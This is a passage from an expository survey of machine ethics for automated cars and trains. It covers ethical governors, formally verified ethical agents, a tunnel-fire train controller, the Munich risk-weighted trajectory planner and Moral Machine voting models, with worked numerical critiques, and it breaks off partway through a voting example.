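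The method makes the engineers' tolerance for risk visible, but the formula allows more risk on shorter journeys. If engineers keep *M* at 78.4 and the same car makes a 10-minute journey, the gain from not waiting rises to 1/10 − 1/11, or about 0.0091. The car will then run a light with a crash probability of up to about 1 in 8,600, which is 23 times the risk it would accept on the longer trip. That would be hard to defend as a rule for drivers. To avoid it, engineers would have to recalculate *M* for every journey or value time differently.

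The standard's categories also describe how often a harm occurs, but the method applies them to a single red light. If a million cars each ran one red light a day, with a 5 in a million risk of crashing each time, there would be about five crashes a day. Lopez-Miguel acknowledged that the example uses no real data and that the probability of a crash would change if many cars used the method. Traffic lights work because most drivers obey them. If enough cars ran red lights, crossing on green would become dangerous, and cars might start stopping at green and driving through on red.

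### Ethical governors

Engineers can build constraints, costs and rankings into the planner. They can also put the ethical rules in a separate layer that checks what the rest of the machine proposes. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) reviewed the systems that researchers had built with such a layer.

The usual starting point is the ethical governor that Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed for autonomous weapons. It intercepts any command that involves lethal force and collects evidence about the situation. It compares this evidence with prohibitions and obligations from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and vetoes the command if it would breach any of them. If the command passes, the governor looks for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is most likely to neutralise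 the target while limiting harm to others. A governor in a car could similarly veto a command to cross the line if it had evidence of an oncoming vehicle.

Arkin's group assumed that the weapon could identify targets accurately, and their test scenarios supplied this information in advance. Dennis and Fisher found the same gap in most of the systems they reviewed. The researchers had concentrated on reasoning about the facts and used very simple methods, or none, to establish them.

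A governor that can only veto commands cannot start a rescue. Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory therefore built a "consequence engine", which simulates the robot's possible actions and the movements of people nearby. It scores each action on how close people and the robot would each come to danger and how close the robot would get to its goal, then takes a weighted sum of the scores. The robot can leave its task to intercept someone walking towards a hazard.

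Dennis, Fisher and colleagues wanted a system whose choices they could prove correct. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), they built a software agent for uncrewed aircraft that stores beliefs, goals and intentions. In normal flight, the agent follows ordinary procedures, which the designers assume they have already checked. In an emergency, a planner proposes several plans and labels each with the ethical principles it would violate, such as "do not collide with people". The agent then selects the least unethical plan available, using a stored ethical policy that ranks the principles by how bad it is to violate them.

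In a road emergency, a van might pull out too late for the car to stop. The car would hit the van if it braked, hit a pedestrian if it swerved right, and cross a solid line if it swerved left. If the policy ranks hitting a person as worst and crossing a line as least bad, the agent swerves left.

### What a proof shows

Dennis and colleagues checked the agent with model checking, in which a program works through every possible run of a model of the system and tests whether a stated property always holds. They proved that whenever the agent selected a plan that violated a principle, every other plan it had was worse under the policy. They claim only that the agent selects the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

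The proof provides more than testing can, because no test can cover every combination of plans. But it covers only the plans the planner proposes. If the planner never suggests crossing the line, the agent will hit the van and the proof will still hold. The same limit applies to *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017), which describes a road vehicle that, when it can, hits the obstacle likely to suffer less damage. The paper checks this behaviour formally in a simple grid world, and states that its aim is to verify the agent's plans, not to evaluate a real application.

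The proof also assumes that the agent's beliefs are true, which depends on its sensors. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, measured how much this matters for a train. They had already verified a control system for driving through a shunting yard, assuming that it detected every signal correctly. They then connected it to a real neural network and ran 500 simulations of each of several versions.

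With no further protection, the train was never in danger, but only because it hardly moved, as the network kept detecting stop signals that weren't there. The researchers then added a map of the signals, so that the train ignored detections in the wrong place and stopped if it failed to detect a signal where there should be one. Most trains now made progress, but only 82.8% of the runs were safe. When the researchers also added a program to double-check the network's detections, only 63.0% were safe. The program removed every false detection, but it also rejected many correct ones, and some trains then passed stop signals. Gruteser and colleagues used images sampled from videos and a network that they admitted was imperfect, so these percentages are weak evidence about trains in service. The results do show that a verified controller can still be unsafe when its perception fails.

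A proof also cannot show that the ranking is right. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) illustrated this with a robot whose software ranked actions by Asimov's three laws. The group proved that the robot would break the third law, which tells it to protect itself, only if every alternative broke one of the first two, but pointed out that this did not establish whether Asimov's laws matched the values of the people affected.

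One answer is to ask those people to approve the rules. Dennis and Fisher doubted that this would be enough, citing a smart home that would not evacuate its residents during a fire at night. Its software applied the principle of double effect, a doctrine with roots in Catholic theology that forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. In the model, getting people to safety was worth +10 and having the lights on was worth −1, because it uses electricity. The residents needed the lights to see their way out, which made a small harm the means to a large benefit, so the software ruled out the evacuation.

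Each rule and value in the model looked sensible, and the researchers thought many people would have missed the problem. They could not agree on how to fix it, although they later leaned towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of the lights being on. They advise verifying the general rule and also particular scenarios, such as that the house always evacuates people in a fire, by day or night.

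Newer work extends these proofs to behaviour over time. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes several projects that use deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to state requirements for an AI system's behaviour. Such a rule could require a car that has crossed the line to return to its lane, which is hard to express if the software evaluates each moment separately.

### A controller for a burning train

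Trentesaux and Karnouskos (2022), in *Engineering ethical behaviors in autonomous industrial cyber-physical human systems*, combined fixed rules with predicted consequences in an ethical controller, and used a train as one of their two examples. The controller works as follows:

1. Sensors report an event, such as a fire alarm, and the state of the train, such as being in a tunnel. The controller checks whether its designers anticipated this combination.
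2. If the situation is normal and poses no ethical risk, ordinary control continues. A safety filter limits the commands, for example by capping the speed.
3. If the designers anticipated the situation and it does pose an ethical risk, the controller applies fixed rules. When the rules leave several options open, or rule out every option, it tests the possibilities in a digital twin, which is a computer model of the train and its surroundings.
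4. If the designers did not anticipate the situation, the controller has no rules for it. It simulates a set of default actions and selects the one with the best predicted result.
5. Before it carries out a decision based on simulation, the controller records the decision and the data behind it.

The record lets investigators find out why the train acted as it did. Fisher and colleagues argued that this matters for certification, since a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit stored needs a repair, while one that speeds to avoid an accident may be working properly. Designers can also use the record to write a rule for a situation they had missed and install it on the whole fleet. Trentesaux and Karnouskos wanted the controller to meet unknown situations as rarely as possible.

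In their example, a fire breaks out on a train with 90 passengers in a tunnel. If the train stops at once, passengers have to escape through the tunnel. If it continues to the exit, they can get away more easily, but the fire has more time to spread while the doors are closed. The designers anticipated a fire and allowed three responses, so the controller simulates all of them, starting from the positions of the passengers and the train:

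| Response | Saved | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Stop immediately | 63 | 27 |
| Stop at the end of the tunnel | 84 | 6 |
| Stop 300 m beyond the tunnel | 83 | 7 |

The controller therefore takes the train to the end of the tunnel and records why.

The designers of a simulated factory planned for one fire but did not anticipate two starting at once, with 37 workers inside. The usual response, sounding the alarm and opening all the doors, leads to 9 casualties. Directing everyone to the west exit reduces this to 5, but directing them to the north exit raises it to 16, and to the east exit, 25, so bad advice would be much worse than none. Trentesaux and Karnouskos assumed that all the workers would follow the advice, and they warned that a faulty sensor could lead the controller to give the wrong instructions.

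### How much the casualty figures prove

Trentesaux and Karnouskos cautioned readers not to take their figures literally. The simulated passengers react in simple, fixed ways, and the model of how fire spreads is not realistic. A passenger exposed to more than a certain temperature counts as dead, and anyone else counts as saved. The researchers mentioned that people trapped in a tunnel might choke, but their definition of a casualty does not account for smoke.

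The best two responses differ by one person out of 90. The researchers reported a single result for each, with no margin of error, so a slightly faster fire or a slower crowd might reverse the order. The 21-person difference between stopping at once and stopping at the tunnel's end is more convincing, but it comes from the same model.

Simulations also take time. At 80 km/h a train covers about 22 metres a second, so it would travel more than 200 metres during ten seconds of computing. "Stop immediately" would then bring it to a halt in a different place, and the fire would have grown. Trentesaux and Karnouskos recognised that the controller would have to repeat its simulations quickly as the situation changed, and suggested training it on many scenarios in advance. They saw handing control to a person in an emergency as, at most, a temporary arrangement, because people may react too slowly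 or misjudge the situation. With a model this crude, though, a person watching the cameras may well have better information about the fire than the controller has.

Safety engineering already aims to reduce deaths, but Trentesaux and Karnouskos argued that safety is one part of machine ethics, which also covers matters such as privacy, politeness, accountability and altruism. They classed helping people escape a fire as altruism. They also argued that designers who leave out such abilities will get worse results, citing the 84 people saved instead of 63. In an earlier paper, *Ethical Behaviour Aspects of Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), they had complained that engineers often treat ethics as an add-on.

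Stopping immediately is a poor baseline, which weakens the comparison. Trentesaux and Karnouskos explained that a rule to stop in case of fire does not mean "stop right now", and that a human train conductor would look for a better place than a tunnel or a high bridge. Engineers could run the same simulations while designing the line and write a fixed rule to leave the tunnel before stopping. That rule would also save 84 people, with no delay for computing. An ethical controller would do better only if the best place to stop varied from one fire to another, for example with the length of the tunnel or the carriage where the fire started. The researchers did not test this.

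The controller goes beyond an ordinary emergency brake in one respect, because it explicitly represents an ethically relevant fact. It stores a prediction of how many people will die and uses that prediction to select an action. But a total leaves out much of what is at stake, including who would die under each action. Driving on to the exit keeps the passengers nearest the fire shut in with it for longer, so that the others can escape more easily. This is risk transfer in Menon and Alexander's sense, so designers would have to justify it even though fewer people die overall. Some of the six who die in the simulation might have lived if the train had stopped at once.

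## How a car can weigh harm when it plans its path

The controller for the burning train predicted deaths and chose between three responses. Several times a second, a car selects a path that puts everyone nearby at some small risk, but it seldom has to choose who will die. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, classed a car that only tries to avoid crashes as an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. Such a car has no basis for choosing between paths that are all likely to hurt someone. A trajectory planner that estimates the harm to each person can compare those paths, and it can use the same estimates in ordinary traffic.

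### One planning cycle

Suppose a car is about to pass a cyclist on a narrow one-way street, with an empty lorry parked on the other side. The car may knock the cyclist down if it keeps close to her, but if it moves towards the other side, it may hit the lorry and injure its own passenger.

In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) describes a planner that would handle this in five steps:

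1. **Perceive.** Sensors and software establish where the car is and where the cyclist and the lorry are.
2. **Predict.** A neural network uses up to two seconds of the cyclist's past movement, the movement of others around her and a map of the road. For every tenth of a second ahead, it gives her most likely position and a bell-shaped spread of other positions around it.
3. **Generate.** The software combines several sideways positions with several speeds to produce a set of smooth candidate paths. Each path covers the next two seconds, or about 28 metres at 50 km/h.
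4. **Score.** The software sorts the paths by whether they are acceptable and gives each of the best group a cost.
5. **Execute.** The car starts along the cheapest path. At the next time step the cycle begins again, with new information about the cyclist.

Roff (2018) argued in *The folly of trolleys* that an automated car makes a series of choices under uncertainty, so the important moral decisions are which objectives and values engineers give it. In a trolley case, by contrast, someone makes one choice and knows exactly what will follow.

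Engineers can add ethics here by limiting the risk a path may carry or by counting risk to people in the path's score. Without either, the score might include only speed, comfort and a safe distance from obstacles, and the software would treat the cyclist and the lorry simply as obstacles to avoid.

### From a possible collision to a risk

The best-known planner to use both methods comes from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where Geisslinger wrote his thesis. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, define a person's risk from a collision as:

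*R* = *p* × *H*

Here *p* is the probability of the collision and *H* is the harm it would do to that person, on a scale from 0 to 1. To find *p*, the software takes the predicted spread of the cyclist's positions at each moment and adds up the probability that falls inside the space the car would occupy.

Estimating *H* takes two steps. The software first works out how abruptly the collision would change the person's speed. For road users A and B with masses *m* and speeds *v*, whose directions of travel differ by an angle *α*, the change for A is:

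Δ*v* = *m*ᴮ ÷ (*m*ᴬ + *m*ᴮ) × √(*v*ᴬ² + *v*ᴮ² − 2*v*ᴬ*v*ᴮ cos *α*)

The square root is the speed at which the two approach each other. Suppose the car weighs 1,410 kg and travels at 14 metres per second, while the cyclist and her bicycle weigh 90 kg and travel in the same direction at 4 metres per second, so the two approach at 10 metres per second. In a collision, the cyclist's speed changes by 1,410/1,500 of that speed, or 9.4 metres per second, and the car's changes by 0.6.

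The second step converts this change into harm:

*H* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*ₐ))

This formula gives the probability of an injury rated at least 3 on a standard medical scale, which runs from minor to untreatable. The result is an S-shaped curve that stays close to 0 for gentle collisions and approaches 1 for violent ones. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, with *c*ₐ depending on which part of the vehicle is hit. They used separate curves for people inside vehicles and people without that protection, so the same change in speed gives a higher estimate of harm for a cyclist than for a driver.

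The model does not rank death against a lifelong disability, since both count as serious injuries. It ignores property damage, and it also leaves out age, sex and quality of life, as ethics committees recommend. Other factors are missing because, as Geisslinger noted, a planner has no information on how many people are in another vehicle, where they are sitting or what safety equipment they have. A full minibus and a van with only a driver could therefore get the same harm score.

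The software now has a risk for the cyclist at each moment of each path. For each path, it uses the highest of these values as the cyclist's overall risk. Adding them would overstate the risk, because a collision that is possible after 1.0 second and one that is possible after 1.1 seconds are largely the same collision. The software treats risks from different road users as independent, so if the passenger faces a risk of 0.01 from one and 0.02 from another, the combined risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or 0.0298.

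### One limit and four costs

Geisslinger and colleagues sort the candidate paths into four levels. The lowest level contains paths that the car physically cannot follow, the second contains paths that lead to a collision, the third contains paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and the highest contains valid paths. The planner always selects from the highest level that contains a path. If overtaking a group of cyclists exceeds the risk limit and staying behind them does not, the car stays behind.

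The car may exceed the limit only when no valid path exists. The cost function adds up risk, discomfort and delay for valid paths, but includes only risk when there are none.

The cost of risk, *J*, combines four principles:

*J* = *w*₁*T* + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*M* − *w*₁*D*

(The paper repeats *T* in the last term, but its text makes clear that *D* is meant.) The engineers choose the weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃. For *n* people, the four terms are:

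| Term | Principle | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | Least total risk | The sum of everyone's risks ÷ *n* |
| *E* | Equal treatment | The average difference in risk between two people, over all pairs |
| *M* | Priority for the worst-off | The greatest harm that anyone could suffer, raised to the power *γ* |
| *D* | Responsibility | The sum of each person's risk × that person's responsibility, *r* |

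The first term is utilitarian, and the third comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the people who are worst off under them. The team applied his idea to the size of the harm and ignored its probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing the cyclist counts as much in *M* as a one-in-ten chance. Because harm is never more than 1, setting *γ* above 1 makes the term smaller, which is meant to compensate for leaving out probability.

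The responsibility term makes the planner give less weight to the risk to people who helped create it. Geisslinger and colleagues give three grounds for assigning responsibility. The first is breaking traffic rules. The software calculates the area that each road user could legally reach, and someone who collides with the car outside that area bears some responsibility. The second is weight and speed, so drivers of motor vehicles always bear a little responsibility. The third is how much room each party had to act, which is why the driver behind is usually responsible for a rear-end collision. They hoped the term would also discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of automated cars just because they know the cars will stop.

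A person's responsibility, *r*, is always below 1, so that everyone's risk still counts. This works only if *D* is divided by the number of people, as *T* is, but the printed formula omits the division. With two people and *r* = 0.6, it would add half of the responsible person's risk and then subtract 0.6 of it. Putting that person in more danger would then improve a path's score, which the team explicitly wanted to avoid.

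The equality term can cause what philosophers call levelling down. Suppose one path gives the cyclist a risk of 0.010 and the passenger a risk of 0.002. Then *T* is 0.006 and *E* is 0.008, for a total of 0.014. If a second path leaves the cyclist's risk unchanged but raises the passenger's to 0.008 by making a collision more likely, *T* rises to 0.009 but *E* falls to 0.002, for a total of 0.011. With equal weights, the planner would rate the second path better on risk, although it is worse for the passenger and no better for anyone. With two people, engineers can prevent this by giving equality less than half the weight of total risk.

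In their reply to the Munich team, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected to how the planner combines such principles. According to a later study of the planner, they argued that the team had taken some principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain situations.

### Two ways past a cyclist

The car on the narrow street shows how they conflict. Path A passes closer to the cyclist, and Path B passes closer to the lorry. The example uses collision probabilities far higher than those in ordinary driving so that the numbers are easier to read.

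| | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Total | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 | 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Path B | 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.004 | 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.015 |

A planner that minimises total risk takes Path A, while one that protects whoever faces the greatest risk takes Path B. Adding the two figures with equal weight gives 0.034 for both paths, so even a slight change in their relative weights determines whether the car moves towards the cyclist or the lorry.

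The Munich formula gives a different result because its worst-off term, *M*, measures harm rather than risk. The greatest possible harm is 0.8 on both paths, so *M* is the same for both. The average risk, *T*, is 0.009 for Path A and 0.0095 for Path B. The difference between the two people, *E*, is 0.014 for A and 0.011 for B. With equal weights and nobody at fault, *T* and *E* total 0.023 for A and 0.0205 for B, so the car takes Path B.

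If the cyclist is riding against the traffic rules, the planner discounts her risk. At *r* = 0.5, and with the missing division restored, Path A scores 0.019 and Path B 0.0195, so the car now chooses Path A, which passes closer to her. It makes this switch once *r* exceeds about 0.42. Geisslinger and colleagues left it to future research to decide how much responsibility each kind of violation should carry.

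The estimate of injury matters just as much. If *H* for the cyclist is 0.7 instead of 0.8, Path A is better by both total risk and highest risk. If it is 0.9, Path B is better by both. The two rules disagree only within a narrow range of *H*. Engineers estimated *H* from crash records, and a modest error could affect the cyclist more than the choice of ethical theory.

### What the Munich simulations found

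Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and others were designed by hand to be dangerous. The scenarios covered towns, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China.

The team compared three planners. The ethical one used the risk formula with equal weights, the selfish one minimised only the risk to the automated car, and the standard one ignored risk. Since most risks were close to zero, the team focused on the 100 highest values for each group of road users.

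The ethical and selfish planners both considered risk, and both reduced it for everyone. The automated car faced similar risks under either planner, but other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much lower risks under the ethical one. The ethical planner transferred some risk from them to the car, reducing their risk by more than it increased the car's. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than people in vehicles because a collision harms them more.

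The simulated accidents gave weaker support. When the team added up the harm from all 2,000 scenarios, the overall pattern was similar, but pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attributed this to the small number of accidents and to inaccuracies in the risk model. The evidence that the ethical planner protects vulnerable people therefore comes mainly from risks calculated with the same model that guided its choices.

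The other road users in these simulations followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the team left the responsibility principle out of the test. The results are therefore no evidence that the principle works. The risk model also included only one source of uncertainty, the future movement of other people, and assumed that the car had detected everyone correctly.

Equal weights do not give the terms equal influence on the choice of path. In the two-path example, the average risk is about 0.009, while the greatest harm is 0.8, which becomes 0.64 if *γ* is 2. The worst-off term is then about 70 times larger than the term for total risk. If a third path reduced the greatest possible harm from 0.8 to 0.75, the planner would choose it even if it raised the average risk to 0.08. Engineers would have to set *γ* at about 21 to make the two terms similar in size in this example. Judging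 a planner's priorities therefore requires knowing the sizes of the terms as well as their weights.

### Risk from the other person's point of view

An automated car and a human driver can judge the likelihood of the same collision differently. Suppose the automated car overtakes through a slower vehicle's blind spot and moves in front of it. The automated car has detected the other vehicle throughout, so it calculates that the manoeuvre is safe. But the other driver hasn't seen it coming and might brake or swerve.

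Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argued that planners should consider risk from both the car's perspective and other people's. They hypothesised that minimising risk from the car's perspective may not minimise it from other people's, and may even increase it. They identified two reasons: a collision can injure one party more than the other, and each party may be more or less certain about what the other will do.

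They built a planner that could minimise any of three costs:

- The egoistic cost is the average risk of a collision with each other road user, as the car estimates it from its own perspective.
- The altruistic cost is the corresponding average from the perspectives of the other road users.
- The collective cost is (egoistic cost + altruistic cost) ÷ 2.

The planner balanced the selected penalty against keeping to a planned route and speed. Because it had no direct access to other drivers' expectations, the researchers assumed that those drivers expected the car to follow its planned path, with some uncertainty, and set that uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high.

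Tolksdorf and colleagues used 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 involving merging traffic and 65 recorded on the US 101 highway. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic cost function and three times with each of the other two, for a total of 4,781 simulations.

Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%, depending on the level of uncertainty. It raised the automated car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic planner had the worst overall result because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently protecting others much better than the collective planner did.

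The planners also drove differently. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left before another vehicle arrived, while the other two waited for it to pass. In a merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers' uncertainty was low, but slowed down and joined behind the next vehicle when uncertainty was moderate or high. Considering other people did not always slow the car down. When uncertainty was low, the collective car travelled an average of 94.2 metres in the merging scenarios, compared with 92.6 for the egoistic car. At T-junctions it travelled slightly less far.

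These results support the hypothesis within the simulation, but the percentages measure the cost function that the planner was minimising, not reductions in injuries. About nine in ten scenarios were designed by hand, and the other road users did not react to the car. The researchers acknowledged that models of how other people predict an automated car are still at an early stage. A real planner would need such a model, because a car that overestimated how well others had seen it would drive more assertively when it should slow down.

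Tolksdorf and colleagues were only partly right to criticise the Munich planner for ignoring both kinds of difference between road users. The planner's harm model assigns a cyclist and a driver different injuries from the same collision because it accounts for their masses and protection. But it predicts everyone's movements from the automated car's perspective alone, so it would miss the danger in the blind-spot example. The newer study simplified how speed affects severity when it switched perspectives, which made its own results less sensitive to differences in injury.

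### Learned planners and the step to real roads

Several groups have built on the Munich method. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) still compares paths by the risk to each road user and improves the network that predicts their movements. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) instead proposes evaluating paths by how well they fit human reasons.

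In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used the Munich definition of risk to train a planner by reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error. In their system, EthicAR, a neural network selects a sideways position, a speed and a time in which to reach them, rather than scoring a fixed set of paths. Conventional software then calculates a smooth path and steers the car along it.

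During training, the network receives a reward for driving well and a separate cost for putting people at risk. If *J* is the total expected reward, *D* the total expected risk and *η* the most risk the engineers will allow, the training looks for behaviour that makes *J* as large as possible while keeping *D* at or below *η*. To do this, it maximises:

*J* − *λ*(*D* − *η*)

If the network's behaviour exceeds the limit, the training program raises *λ*, which penalises risk more heavily. Once the behaviour is within the limit, the program can lower *λ* again. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the program also replays them more often than ordinary ones.

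Li and Okhrin tested EthicAR on data from real traffic with pedestrians and cyclists, and reported that it reduced risk more than the methods they compared it with while still driving well. The system predicted the movements of vehicles, but the researchers gave it the paths that pedestrians and cyclists actually took, with some random error added. This part of the test was easier than driving on a real street, where a car has to predict what these people will do, such as whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb.

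Learning also makes the moral choice harder to inspect. In the Munich planner, an engineer can list the paths that were compared and see the score each one received. In EthicAR, the engineer can see the limit and the definition of risk, but how the network applies them to a particular cyclist depends on its training.

As of February 2023, the Munich team had validated its algorithm only in simulation and planned to test it on the road with EDGAR, the university's research vehicle (TUM, 2023). EDGAR has since driven in Berlin under Level 4 conditions, All About Industries reported in connection with a June 2026 conference. That drive tested a method inspectors could use to check automated cars in real traffic, not the ethical planner, so the evidence for the planner still comes from simulations.

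The team published the planner's code, so anyone can examine it. According to the instructions for TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, running all 2,000 scenarios should take about 48 hours with ten parallel processes and a graphics processor. Each scenario therefore takes one process roughly 14 minutes, including the time to save records. Research code is often slow, but a planner in a moving car has only a fraction of a second to choose a path.

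### Who chooses the weights

The code comes with ready-made settings for the ethical, selfish and standard planners, so a user can change how the car weighs harm by selecting a different set of numbers. Geisslinger and colleagues recommended no particular values for the weights or for the maximum acceptable risk. They wanted a social consensus among all road users to determine these values, and thought that different countries, cultures or even individuals might need different ones. Geisslinger later ran a survey to find weights that people would prefer.

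Letting individuals set the weights would be hard to reconcile with the planner's purpose. Geisslinger cited research in which people agreed that automated cars should minimise overall risk but preferred cars that put their own safety first. Many buyers might therefore choose the selfish planner, and the cyclist would have no say. Manufacturers also have an incentive to favour the people inside the car, who are their customers.

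In a book about self-driving cars, Kirchmair and Paulo insist that "we the people have to decide" whom to save (quoted in Hölzer 2025, *Enter Technico*). A public decision would give the weights more legitimacy than a manufacturer's would, but voters would have to understand what they were choosing. As the two-path example shows, "protect the worst-off" can refer to harm or to risk, and the car may behave differently depending on which the engineers meant.

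Voters would also have to decide whether it is acceptable to expose people to more danger because they are better protected. The Munich planner moves some risk from cyclists to the people in the car, who have a metal shell around them. This is easy to defend, since the passengers benefit from the journey and the car creates most of the danger.

The same arithmetic can favour people who need less protection. Suppose a 1,500 kg automated car is driving between a 15,000 kg lorry and a 1,000 kg car, and is equally likely to collide with either at 10 metres per second. If it hit the lorry, its speed would change by 9.1 metres per second and the lorry's by 0.9. If it hit the small car, its speed would change by 4 metres per second and the small car's by 6. Because the probability of serious injury rises steeply with the change in speed, the collision with the lorry would probably do more harm in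 total. A planner that minimised total risk would therefore drive closer to the small car than to the lorry.

The people in the small car would then face more danger because their vehicle is light, and the lorry driver would face less because the lorry is so dangerous to others. The responsibility term would barely correct this, because it discounts the lorry driver's risk, which is already close to zero.

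### Small distances and millions of trips

A planner can distribute risk unfairly even if nobody crashes. Munich's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) pointed out that routine decisions about when to brake and how much distance to keep also determine who faces more danger. Geisslinger illustrated this with a car driving between a lorry and a cyclist. Moving towards the cyclist increases her risk, and moving towards the lorry increases the risk to the car's passengers.

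A human driver's distance from cyclists can vary by 20 centimetres from one street to the next, depending on habit, but a planner applies the same preference in every car that runs the software. Suppose a fleet passes cyclists 10 million times a day, and passing 20 centimetres closer raises the probability of a serious injury by 1 in 200 million each time. Over a year, the fleet would make 3.65 billion passes and seriously injure about 18 more cyclists. An investigator looking at any one of these collisions would probably find nothing wrong with the car's position.

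This is risk transfer, as with the platform doors that endanger repair crews. A railway engineer can see the transfer on a drawing of the station, but on the road it appears only in statistics. Geisslinger warned that if manufacturers favour their own passengers, collisions between automated cars and lorries could fall faster than other kinds of accident. Total deaths might still fall, and the manufacturers could truthfully advertise safer roads even though cyclists received less than their share of the improvement.

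A maximum acceptable risk would not necessarily prevent this, because the planner applies it to one path at a time and does not count the risk from other passes. If 100 automated cars pass a cyclist on each of the 220 days a year she commutes, that makes 22,000 passes a year. For her annual risk of death to stay within the German railway limit of 1 in 100,000, each pass could carry a risk of no more than about 1 in 2.2 billion.

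## Learning moral behaviour from human judgments

Engineers who don't want to choose the weights themselves can ask people to judge particular cases, then have software find the weights that best fit the answers. This bottom-up design usually takes four steps. Researchers collect judgments, for example by showing people two ways for a car to pass a cyclist and asking which is better. They fit a model to predict each person's answers, then combine these models into one because people disagree. The car uses the combined model to choose between its options.

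Designers still make moral choices when they decide which facts to show people, because the model cannot give weight to a fact they leave out.

### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of such judgments comes from the Moral Machine, a website that an MIT-led team launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.6 million decisions by about 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries and territories.

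Visitors to the site saw a self-driving car about to crash. Whether it stayed on course or swerved, it would kill one group of characters and spare another. Each group had between one and five members, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the others tested six factors twice each: age, gender, fitness, social status, number, and whether the characters were people or pets. The site also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. This design let the researchers estimate the average effect of each of the nine factors separately.

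Each effect is a difference in the probability of being spared. For age it was 0.49, which means visitors choosing between a younger group and an older one spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%. The three strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare women, the physically fit, people of higher status and people who were crossing legally. They had only a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers.

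Almost half a million visitors gave usable details about themselves. Men and women, rich and poor, and conservatives and progressives differed in how strongly they held these preferences, but no group reversed any of them.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues compared 130 of them and found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. It was stronger in the Southern cluster, mostly Latin American countries and places with French influence, where visitors also strongly preferred sparing women. Visitors from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. Visitors from countries with greater income inequality treated high-status and low-status characters more unequally.

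The sample is huge but not necessarily representative, because people chose to visit the site. Most of those who gave their details were men in their 20s or 30s who had been to college. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the US population by age, gender, income and education, only the small effect for pedestrians and passengers changed noticeably. This suggests that imbalances in those four characteristics did little to distort the American results, but reweighting cannot reveal the views of people who would never play such a game.

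The answers a survey offers may affect its results more than who takes it. Visitors had to choose which group to spare, so they could not ask the car to ignore age or status. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this design produced the apparent preference for unequal treatment. When they let people choose equal treatment, most did.

### Turning the answers into a vote

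Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) carried out the remaining steps in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, using Moral Machine data on 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million people, an average of about 14 each.

They described each outcome with 23 numbers, *x*, such as how many girls, doctors or dogs it involved and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Each voter's model has a weight for each number. Multiplying the numbers by the weights, *β*, and adding the results gives the outcome a score, *β* · *x*. The probability that the voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is:

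*P* = Φ(*β* · *x* − *β* · *z*)

The function Φ, based on the bell curve, turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 84%. The software looks for the weights that make the voter's answers most probable.

The researchers combined the voters' models by averaging their weights in advance, because a car in an emergency has no time to run 1.3 million models. The car only has to score each available outcome with the average weights and choose the highest-scoring one. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, in their model, this outcome would be a winner under most common voting rules, which is why they call the method voting. They intended it only for dilemmas that the car could no longer avoid and the law did not settle.

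Averaging can still overrule a majority. Suppose a car can save either two adults or one child, and three voters have these simplified weights:

| | Weight per adult | Weight per child | Score for two adults | Score for one child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
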